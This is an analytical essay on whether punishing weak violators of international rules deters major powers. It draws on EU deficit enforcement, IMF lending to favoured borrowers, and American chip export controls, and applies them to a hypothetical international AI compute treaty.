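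Germany and France, the two countries that the ministers spared, both had deficits back under 3% of GDP by 2006, helped by a recovery. Germany wrote a limit on borrowing into its constitution in 2009 and has met the 3% rule in most years since, while France has exceeded it in most years since 2002. Even if both countries learned in 2003 that they were exempt, only France made much use of the exemption. This suggests that German voters and politicians influenced German budgets more than anything the ministers might do.

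Among the smaller members, the Netherlands, which had objected to sparing France and Germany, went slightly over the limit in 2003. The ministers opened a procedure against it in June 2004, months after they had spared the two larger countries, and it corrected its deficit within a year. Greece ran up the deficits that nearly broke the euro, but it is weak evidence that the ministers' leniency made smaller members less compliant, because revised figures published in 2004 showed that it had been over the limit every year since 1997. Hungary joined the EU in 2004 and let its deficit reach about 9% of GDP two years later, but that was an election year, and Hungary could not be fined because it did not use the euro.

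### What the 2011 voting rule changed

After the debt crisis, the EU tried to make leniency harder. Since December 2011, a fine the Commission recommends for a euro country goes through unless a qualified majority of ministers votes to block it. Previously, the Commission needed a qualified majority to support the fine. In 2003, France and Germany escaped the next stage of the disciplinary procedure by denying the Commission enough votes. Under the new rule, they could not have escaped a fine that way.

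In March 2012, EU finance ministers imposed the first financial penalty under the deficit rules, suspending €495 million of Hungary's development funds for the following year. In the same week they let Spain, whose deficit was much bigger, miss its agreed target for 2012. Hungary had been in breach since it joined the EU, while Spain had run surpluses until 2007, so the different treatment may not have been the favouritism that several people alleged at the time. Hungary tightened its budget, and the ministers lifted the suspension in June, before Hungary lost any money.

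The first real test of the voting rule came in 2016. In July the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, so the Commission had to propose fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, though it could recommend reducing them. It recommended reducing them to zero, and the ministers accepted. Ministers had protected each other from the Commission under the old rule, but this time the Commission itself spared the two countries, because it now faced the political trouble that a fine would cause.

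France's case never got that far. The ministers extended its deadline in 2013 and again in 2015. When a French interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, in May 2016 why France got so much leeway, he answered, "Because it is France." The voting rule applied to all euro members, but a country could be fined under it only if the Commission had accused that country of missing its deadline.

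The EU revised the pact again in 2024 and reduced the fines to up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, partly in the hope that the Commission would be less afraid to propose them. At the start of 2026 nine countries, including France and Italy, were in the excessive deficit procedure, but the EU had never fined a country for running an excessive deficit. The only fines it had imposed under these rules were on Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018, because regional authorities had misreported their figures.

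Romania has felt more pressure than France. In July 2025 the ministers formally decided that it had not done enough, which put its EU funds at risk. Its government raised taxes and froze public pay. But Romania also had the largest deficit in the EU, over 9% of GDP in 2024, and investors were already charging it more to borrow, so it would probably have had to take similar steps without the pact.

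### The IMF and its favoured borrowers

The IMF provides better evidence because it has punished many more countries. It lends to governments in instalments, provided they meet targets for things like government borrowing and central bank reserves. When a government misses its targets, the IMF usually stops paying until its executive board agrees to resume. The countries that supply most of the IMF's money have the most votes on the board.

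*The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. Stone measured how long each suspension of lending lasted and how long each country then stayed in good standing. He chose these measures because suspensions are mostly automatic when a country misses its targets, while the decision to resume lending leaves more room for politics.

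If donors intervene to protect their friends, countries with powerful friends should get shorter suspensions. Stone measured friendship with the United States, France or Britain by American aid, membership of the Commonwealth or of the CFA franc zone (a group of mostly former French colonies whose currencies France guarantees), and voting alongside the donor at the United Nations. He controlled for economic policy, domestic politics and political stability.

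| Tie to a major donor | Estimated effect on a suspension | Smallest effect consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Most American aid in Africa, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | 6 months shorter |
| Membership of the Commonwealth | A year shorter | 2 weeks shorter |

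Countries that voted most like France at the UN also got suspensions at least seven months shorter than those that voted least like it. Neither inflation nor credit growth, which the IMF's targets are supposed to control, helped predict how long a suspension lasted. A country's financial stake in the IMF, which mostly reflects the size of its economy, made no clear difference either. A major violator here is a country that a powerful donor wants to protect, and it may be quite poor.

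The favoured countries that received a lot of American aid behaved worse. A country with no American aid could expect to stay in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt could at the peak of its aid. Egypt was so important to American policy in the Middle East that it was almost immune to IMF conditions in the early 1990s.

Egypt is also a reason for caution. It received about $2 billion a year from the United States, while the average for the 53 countries was $32 million, so the most dramatic figures describe a single country. A more ordinary increase in aid (one standard deviation) shortened a suspension by between a few weeks and three and a half months. Members of the Commonwealth and the franc zone also got short suspensions but were not clearly more likely to break their conditions, so the link between leniency and worse behaviour depends mainly on American aid.

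Stone points out that French and British aid did not do the same damage, which is hard to explain if aid causes it directly, for instance by letting a government put off reforms. Donors might also have had a good reason to be lenient, if they thought a suspension would bring down a fragile government. Stone found no sign that suspensions led to coups, although elected cabinets did tend to last longer while their countries were receiving IMF money.

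### Why small borrowers may not care what Russia gets away with

Stone had found the same pattern among 26 post-Communist countries in the 1990s. Stone's *Lending Credibility* explains it with a model close to the first reading. In the model, the IMF deals with many borrowers at once, and if it fails to carry out a punishment they expect, it loses its reputation with all of them. That loss is the same whichever borrower it spares, but punishing an important borrower has greater drawbacks for the IMF.

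Suppose the IMF would be 30 points worse off if it lost its reputation, 5 points worse off if it suspended a small borrower for a year, and 60 points worse off if it suspended Russia for a year. It can credibly threaten the small borrower with a year's suspension, but everybody knows it would rather lose its reputation than suspend Russia for that long. It can still credibly threaten Russia with a three-month suspension, which would leave the IMF 15 points worse off. In the model, small borrowers have to get back to their original targets before the money resumes, while important ones only have to show some improvement.

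In the model, the IMF suspends important borrowers more often than small ones, because important borrowers get shorter suspensions, which deter less. Anyone who counted suspensions without looking at their length might conclude that the IMF was toughest on the borrowers it favours.

In this model, the IMF's leniency towards Russia does not harm its reputation with Bulgaria, as long as Bulgaria knows that it will not get the same treatment. Officials told Stone more than once in interviews that "Bulgaria is not Russia!" Stone argues that a sender can build a reputation on treating different cases differently, and he contrasts this with the American view that the United States had to fight in Vietnam to show its resolve in Europe.

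But this works only if everybody knows the exemptions beforehand. If the IMF unexpectedly lets a borrower off, the others can no longer tell who is exempt. Stone's equilibrium assumes that any failure to punish as expected causes a general breakdown, so the model cannot show how much damage a single unexpected exemption would do.

### Do organizations suspend powerful members less often?

It is unclear whether these three bodies are typical. Many international organizations can suspend a member's right to vote or attend meetings, and most would lose more by suspending a member that pays a large share of the budget than by suspending one that pays little.

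von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014), in *The Punishment Phase*, collected cases from 1981 to 2007 in which a country had a coup, rigged an election, abused human rights or otherwise slid backwards politically. There were between about 55 and 105 of these a year, and organizations punished only about two a year with a suspension. The paper's abstract reports support for the claim that organizations suspend weaker states more often. The results in the paper itself are less convincing. Poorer and less populous countries did get suspended somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and for human rights violations it ran the other way.

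This may be because there were so few suspensions to study. Population and income per head are also rough measures of what an organization would lose. The only large and significant effect was for countries that an organization had previously suspended and readmitted. They were 29 percentage points more likely to be suspended the next time they offended, but the sample included only two such countries.

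Daniela Donno's *Who Is Punished?* (2010) looked at how regional organizations in Europe and Latin America responded to flawed elections. She argues that members' geopolitical interests and uncertainty about what happened both hinder enforcement. She found that organizations were more likely to act when international observers had monitored the election. That is encouraging for a body that can investigate well, although investigation doesn't remove the geopolitical reasons for sparing an important member.

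Some cases closely fit the idea that international bodies pick easy targets. In March 2008 the African Union sent 1,300 troops to the island of Anjouan, in the Comoros, to remove a leader who had held on to power after an illegal election. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, analysts quoted at the time thought the African Union wanted an easy victory to make up for its troubled missions in Sudan and Somalia. But the African Union also suspended Egypt, one of its biggest funders, after the coup of July 2013.

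The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, spared Russia in 2019 but expelled it in 2022. Its assembly had taken away Russia's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, which left the Council short of money, and in 2019 the assembly restored its rights although Russia still held Crimea. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council suspended it the next day and expelled it within three weeks. Russia had much bigger reasons to invade than anything that happened in the assembly, but the Council's earlier leniency had not led it to show restraint.

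Punishing small members risks driving them out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) point out in *Exit from International Organizations* that several states in Africa's Sahel region responded to suspensions after coups by withdrawing.

### Which reading fits better?

On the whole, the evidence favours the first reading. The IMF data, which are the most systematic, show that ordinary borrowers complied more than favoured ones. The Netherlands corrected its deficit just after France and Germany had escaped punishment, and Greece obeyed the League two years after Italy had defied it. The three-target example also predicts this pattern, because sparing the major power hardly hurt the sender's credibility with weak states.

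Small members did not always obey. Ireland ignored its reprimand, Paraguay left the League, and IMF researchers found that borrowers' failure to comply had interrupted 70% of programmes in the 1990s. Small members seem to have complied when somebody was prepared to withhold something they needed, such as loans or development funds, and much less when they faced only disapproval.

If the second reading is right, small members should have behaved worse after seeing a large one get away with a violation. I see little sign of this in the budget cases, where the worst small offender had started cheating years earlier. But none of these studies compares small members' behaviour before and after such an episode, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. No one can say how much better the small members would have behaved if the large ones had been held to the same rules.

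The second reading fits the League after 1936 much better, perhaps because its rules were meant to protect small members from large countries. Denmark and Finland had joined for that protection, and once the League had failed to restrain two large countries, they had less reason to give up trade on its behalf. A small African borrower, by contrast, loses little when Egypt misses its IMF targets.

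## Would punishing minor violators of an AI agreement deter a major power?

The League, the EU and the IMF had rules to enforce, but as of December 2026 no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no state has faced punishment for breaking one. Any answer is therefore an inference from theory, draft treaties and the closest real case, the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

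### Talks without a treaty

Some binding rules on AI exist. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights and lets governments exempt national security. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe but sets no ceiling on what they may build.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They signed nothing on AI in Beijing in May (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue,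 No Agreement*).

Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work by the end of the month, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two governments are talking more than they used to, but they have not announced a limit that either could break or a penalty for breaking it.

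### Who would punish whom?

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than it took to train many near-frontier models in 2025. Owners would also have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings.

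An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. If it found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres.

But the Council decides by consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to step aside, so China and the United States could each apparently block a finding against itself. Either could certainly veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the draft requires the Council's consensus for every such inspection. Even under Europe's budget rules, Germany and France could not vote on their own cases.

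The formal penalties would therefore mostly threaten everyone except the two most capable violators. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of geopolitical reality, and they have a point, since neither country would likely join a treaty that the other could use against it.

The draft also lets any member with credible evidence of a serious breach take protective action alone as a last resort, with Council review only afterwards. The United States could therefore sabotage a Chinese data centre without China's vote. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. This would greatly reduce the acting country's losses if the target kept its promise, but a government that had just broken the treaty's central rule might well break that promise too.

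Later proposals have added little on penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the technical measures in eight proposals, from chip registries to tamper-proof cameras, and deliberately left out the institutions that would penalize violators. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, addresses an earlier problem, whether governments will still be able to restrain AI by the time they want to.

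Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a violation to lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. He makes the pessimistic assumption that the parties cannot switch off each other's data centres. He thinks few material incentives would then hold the great powers to the agreement, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputation for keeping their word. Punishing another state can't make a major power value that reputation more.

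### Who is weak and who is major?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of research, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Less than a fifth has gone to the rest of the world.

Even China's largest AI data centres are small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

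China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. That gives China over 40% of America's capacity, but it has only about a seventh of America's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Cutting off chips is the obvious way to punish China, and the United States has already cut off much of the supply.

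China is still a major violator by any reasonable definition. A site like Horinger could break MIRI's proposed limit in less than a day. At the full speed the draft gives for an H100, 81,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. Chips run well below full speed in practice, but the job would still take less than a day. A training run a hundred times larger would take around five weeks, while governments often need months to agree on sanctions.

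The United States could also be a major violator, and a more capable one than China. If it broke the treaty, China would have to punish it, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States. The question of whether seeing a weak violator punished would deter a major power therefore applies to Washington as well as Beijing.

The weak violators would mostly be states that host data centres or let smugglers operate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. Malaysia and Singapore are the best-known transit points for smuggled chips.

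But some small countries would count as major violators, because the sender depends on them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need are South Korean. A coalition that cut off any of these countries would soon run short of chips.

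A host country can also become harder to punish as its AI industry grows. American companies are helping to build the Emirates' largest planned AI campus and intend to use it. Once it is running, shutting it down would hurt those companies as well as the Emirates.

### A bigger prize needs a better example

In the three-target example, the major power gained 30 from an unpunished violation and lost 20 if the sender punished it, so it complied when it thought punishment was at least 60% likely. A major power might gain much more from violating an AI treaty, since the first country to build a far more capable system could take a large economic and military lead.

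Suppose this raises the gain from 30 to 80. If the chance of punishment is *x*, a violation is now worth 80(1 − *x*) − 20*x*, or 80 − 100*x*. The major power complies only if punishment is at least 80% likely.

| What the major power has seen | Its estimate, if nobody bluffs | Enough when the gain is 30? | Enough when the gain is 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | No | No |
| The sender punished a weak violator | 42% | No | No |
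| The sender punished a middling violator | 67% | Yes | No |

Punishing a middling violator is no longer enough, though it was before, at least when no sender was bluffing. To raise the estimate to 80%, the sender would have to punish a violator at a loss of at least 50, compared with a loss of 60 for punishing the major power itself.

Bluffing makes this worse. If deterring the major power is worth 20 to every sender, a sender has to lose 70 by punishing a minor violator for the example to deter every time. It would lose less by punishing the major power. Deterrence would probably be worth more than 20, because a violation that gives the major power a large lead also leaves the sender far behind. If it were worth 40, the sender would have to lose 90 on the example.

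A violation might also weaken the penalty. A country that expects its new AI to make it richer and better armed may think it can withstand sanctions. If it expected to lose only 5 from punishment instead of 20, it would comply only if punishment was at least 94% likely.

These numbers assume that the sender's resolve stays the same as the stakes rise, which is questionable. A government that believed a rival's violation might kill everyone would accept far greater losses to stop it than a government trying to protect its chip industry. The major power might then put the chance of punishment above 80% from the start.

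This is a good reason to think that an AI treaty could deter a major power, but it also means that punishing a weak violator would add almost no deterrence. If the major power already expects to be punished, the example is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the example deters it only when it already puts the chance of punishment between 76% and 80%.

### What export controls have shown so far

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls show how one government has treated targets when some were much harder to punish than others, though they are an imperfect comparison for a treaty. China never agreed to the rules, and reselling restricted chips is legal there. The United States also has commercial reasons to sell chips that it wouldn't have for tolerating a dangerous training run.

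ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, was an early test. In 2017 it admitted to breaking American sanctions by selling equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it stopped its main operations within a month.

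On 13 May Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, saying that too many jobs in China had been lost. The next day he linked the decision to trade talks and to his relationship with Xi. In June the department replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine, a further $400 million held in reserve, and new managers and monitors. These penalties were hardly lenient by ordinary standards, but the ban, which had threatened ZTE's survival, was lifted after about three months because Xi asked.

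The United States was more persistent with Huawei, so it does not always give in to Beijing. It restricted sales to the company in 2019, tightened the restrictions the next year, and still had them in place in 2026, although American suppliers lost a major customer.

China mines and processes most of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began to use that leverage by restricting exports of several of them in response to American tariffs. The same month, the US Commerce Department began to require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

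The department dropped the H20 restriction in July. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia's sales had to resume to restart China's shipments of key materials. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so it did not greatly need the chips the United States had conceded.

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist. This affiliates rule would have closed a common loophole, in which a listed firm buys through a subsidiary. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but after he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended the rule for a year and China suspended its new controls.

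China got this result by threatening the United States directly rather than making an example of a smaller country first, and it risked losing much of its largest export market by doing so.

### Smugglers in court, chips for sale

The contrast between weak and major targets was clearest on 8 December 2025. The Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue.

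A smuggler could fairly complain that the government was about to license the H200, the chip he had been convicted of exporting. Prosecutors could answer that licensing lets a government decide who gets the chips and on what terms. Trump also excluded Nvidia's newer chips. But the H200 was far better than any chip the United States had legally allowed China to buy since 2023. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

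Stan reported in September 2026 that the licensed chips were still not moving. The small number of deliveries limits how much hardware China gained, but it has less effect on what Beijing could learn about Washington, which had already decided to allow the sales.

How well did punishing smugglers deter others? Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power and eight times the capacity of Horinger. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists have uncovered, though Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter.

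Its estimate for 2025 is three times as high as for 2024. Prosecutions may still have kept the figure from rising further, since stricter controls had made smuggling more profitable. Several of the largest cases also became public only in late 2025 or in 2026, including an indictment of Supermicro employees accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Governments of transit countries responded more readily than smugglers did. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and in July the country began requiring export permits for them. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February over servers that it suspected contained restricted chips. In the Emirates, the AI company G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to keep access to American technology.

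All three countries wanted American chips and had reason to think they could lose them. Likewise, the small borrowers that complied with the IMF wanted its loans and had reason to think they could lose those. But the three countries' cooperation was incomplete. China's customs data recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI.

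The United States tightened its rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the new restrictions cover exports to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent such computing power legally. Earlier that month, members of Trump's administration were arguing over how strictly to regulate these sales.

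This time China has kept the trade truce, at least for now. Washington risked a summit to close a gap that mattered to Beijing, so the new rule is better evidence of American resolve than another smuggling conviction would have been. But the rule restricts sales to data centres in third countries, and Washington may have expected China to overlook this more readily than a direct penalty.

### What could Beijing infer?

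Chinese officials have not published their conclusions, so what follows is a guess. A careful observer could reasonably conclude that the United States will prosecute individuals, pressure smaller countries and give up billions of dollars of its companies' sales, but that it backs down when China threatens supplies that American factories need.

Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would accept losing a chip market but not a long rare-earth embargo. Slobodan Milošević similarly inferred from NATO's early air strikes that its resolve was limited. Convicting more smugglers wouldn't change Beijing's estimate, since it already assumes that Washington will prosecute people it can arrest.

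There are three reasons for Beijing not to be too confident:

- The retreats came under one president, who openly treated export controls as something to trade. A successor might not.
- American dependence on Chinese rare earths may not last. The United States and its allies have been paying for new mines and magnet factories, and once these are running, punishing China will cost less.
- A chip sale helps a competitor, whereas a secret attempt to build superintelligence could look like a threat to national survival. Milošević's limit, after all, turned out to be too low.

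The third reason is the most important for a treaty. It means that the retreats of 2025 need not ruin an AI agreement's credibility with China, but also that China would learn little from US punishment of a Malaysian data centre about how the United States would respond to a major breach.

### Reasons to punish weak violators anyway

Scher and colleagues want to stop weak violators because any country that built an uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger every other, and their draft for MIRI doesn't rely on making examples of them. They think that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

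Better algorithms would make small violators more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds every year. The largest cluster that their draft agreement leaves unmonitored, equal to 16 H100s, would need about two years at full speed to train an AI using 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued for five years, the same cluster could train an equally capable AI in about three days. The draft would ban much AI research to prevent this.

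Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about enforcement. Inspectors can monitor chips in known buildings, and can track new chips because few factories make them. Enforcement is weakest at hidden sites, because satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, more countries and companies can commit one, and their sites look more like ordinary buildings.

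Catching a weak violator with a small hidden site would therefore be evidence that such sites can be detected. A major power that planned to hide a similar site would have more reason to worry, although its security services might be better at keeping the secret. The catch would matter much less to a major power planning to use a site the size of Horinger, since private researchers have already measured that one from space. They can't see what the chips there are doing, and a smuggling conviction wouldn't show that anyone else can.

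Punishing weak violators can also deprive a major power of their help. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power, closing the smuggling routes would have slowed China considerably. If this cut the major power's gain from a violation by a third, from 80 to about 53, it would comply if it thought punishment at least 73% likely, instead of 80%. In the honest middling example, it thinks punishment only 67% likely, so it would still violate the agreement.

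The best argument for enforcing the rules against weak violators is that major powers may comply only while others do. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that starts far behind but acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading members. He recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice so that they have time to stay ahead.

So far in the example, complying has been worth 0 to the major power. Suppose it instead expects to lose 30 by complying, because a smaller rival is breaking the rules and will overtake it. It would lose only 20 by violating, even if the sender were certain to punish it, so it will violate however resolute the sender looks. Stopping the smaller rival would make complying worth 0 again, and a credible threat of punishment could then deter the major power.

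But other states' compliance can also make cheating more attractive, as it can with limits on weapons. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the major power fears falling behind more than it wants to get ahead. One country has 72% of recent computing power and another has 10%, so no weak violator looks able to overtake either of them soon. That could change if the computing power needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

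## What would make enforcement against a minor violator count with a major one?

A major power learns little from seeing a weak violator punished, because the sender would lose far more by punishing the major power. The sender can try to narrow that difference in losses or look for cases that are harder to dismiss. Either way, it has to do something that an irresolute sender would avoid or that changes its own later incentives.

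*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by doing something expensive that it can't undo, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it backs down, as a leader does by making a promise that voters will remember. A pure sunk cost doesn't change the government's later incentives, and is convincing only because a government that didn't care wouldn't have accepted it. A government that ties its hands loses nothing unless somebody challenges it, but backing down is then worse for it than before. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this also makes war more likely.

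### Making the large punishment cheaper beforehand

A sender that depends on a major power for minerals or markets can build stockpiles, pay for mines elsewhere or agree with its allies to share the losses. Suppose that, in the three-target example, these measures cut the sender's loss from punishing the major power from 60 to 35. Its resolve could still be anything from 0 to 100, so the chance that it would punish rises from 40% to 65%. The major power complies if that chance is at least 60%, so it now complies without having seen anybody punished.

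Punishing a weak violator then only has to preserve an existing belief. If nobody bluffs, punishment raises the estimate from 65% to 68%. Sparing the violator lowers the estimate to about 45%, even allowing for the one sender in ten that does so for unrelated reasons, and deterrence fails.

Preparation also makes other examples more informative. When the major power stood to gain 80 from breaking an AI treaty, it complied only if punishment was at least 80% likely, and the sender had to lose 50 on an example to convince it. If preparation reduces the sender's loss from the large punishment to 35, losing 19 on an example is enough, again assuming nobody bluffs.

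The sender pays for a stockpile now, as with a sunk cost, but the stockpile also reduces the cost of carrying out the threat. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls this a reducible cost and tested it against Fearon's two types and a fourth type, which a government commits itself to paying in instalments. The 1,707 American participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a territory. They were told what the threat cost X on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out.

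| When Country X pays | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid, never recovered (sunk) | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Only if it backs down (tied hands) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Later, in instalments, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Already paid, recovered if it carries out the threat (reducible) | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only the reducible cost helped when it was small. A small sunk cost added nothing, which suggests that punishing a minor violator at little cost to the enforcer would do little to convince a major one. Promised instalments did little even when they were large, so an existing stockpile is probably more convincing than a plan to subsidise new mines.

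The ratings can be compared only within each row. A cost of zero means the same in all four experiments, but the average rating for it ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have changed people's answers considerably. Participants in the last experiment also read that X would get all its money back by carrying out the threat, which no stockpile could ensure.

Lithuania provides a real precedent. It used to buy all its gas from Russia, but in 2014 it opened a floating terminal that let it import liquefied gas by ship. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania stopped buying Russian gas within about six weeks. Germany, which got more than half its gas from Russia and had no such terminal, said it couldn't stop without severe damage to its industry. Lithuania's terminal did not deter Russia. Germany's purchases mattered far more, and Germany had not prepared to do without Russian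 gas.

Preparation takes years, and a major power that sees it coming may cut off supplies before the new mines open. Preparation can also weaken the penalty, since a sender that has already stopped buying from the major power can no longer threaten to stop. If the major power's loss from punishment fell from 20 to 10, it would comply only if punishment was at least 75% likely, so a 65% chance would no longer be enough.

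Still, the money isn't wasted if the major power violates anyway. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, argues that theorists have underrated military mobilization, which can be better than tying one's hands because it leaves the state readier to fight if deterrence fails. Likewise, a sender with a year's supply of magnets is better off in a trade war, whatever the other side thought of its resolve.

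### Choosing cases that hurt the sender

The sender could also punish a violator it would rather not lose, such as an ally or a valued supplier. This is close to a pure sunk cost. In the three-target example, the sender has to lose at least 33 from the case to deter the major power, and more if observers suspect a bluff.

The United States did something like this to Turkey. A 2017 law required the president to impose sanctions on anyone who made a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. In July 2019 Turkey, a NATO ally, received Russia's S-400 air-defence system. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, although Turkish firms made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million replacing them. In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms-buying agency.

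India had ordered the same system in 2018. It accepted the first delivery in December 2021, a year after the sanctions on Turkey, and the United States did not punish India. Washington wanted India's help against China, and India seems to have judged correctly that this would protect it. That same month Indonesia, which Washington needed less, gave up a plan to buy Russian fighter jets, reportedly in part because it feared sanctions under the same law.

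So even a punishment that was fairly expensive for the United States worked better on the weaker observer. India may have thought the United States had given up less than the list of aircraft parts suggests, since the United States and Turkey had been quarrelling for years over Syria and much else. A sender will be tempted to punish allies it has already half given up on, and observers can usually tell.

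The losses could also fall on the sender's own firms, where they are easy to check. Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off, for example, appeared in its public accounts. But a government that penalizes its own company doesn't risk foreign retaliation, which would be a large part of its loss if it punished a major power. It also seems unfair to choose a case because it hurts the sender rather than because the breach was serious. A treaty body that did this often would lose the support it needs to act against a major violator.

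### Binding the sender in advance

The sender can instead tie its hands by adopting a penalty that takes effect automatically, or a fixed schedule of penalties that ignores the violator's size. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that states could make commitments credible by making it hard to back out.

Suppose overriding an automatic penalty would cost the sender 25 in lawsuits, lost votes and angry allies. A sender with a resolve of 35 or more would then rather punish the major power than override the rule, so the major power puts the chance of punishment at 65%, the same as when preparation cut the cost to 35. This time the sender has paid nothing in advance. But if the major power violates anyway, a sender with a resolve of 40 will lose 60 on a punishment it would have preferred to avoid. This risk is the economic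 counterpart of the greater risk of war that Fearon describes.

Enforcing the rule against a weak violator doesn't show that it would be enforced against a major one, because nobody had a strong reason to override it when the violator was weak.

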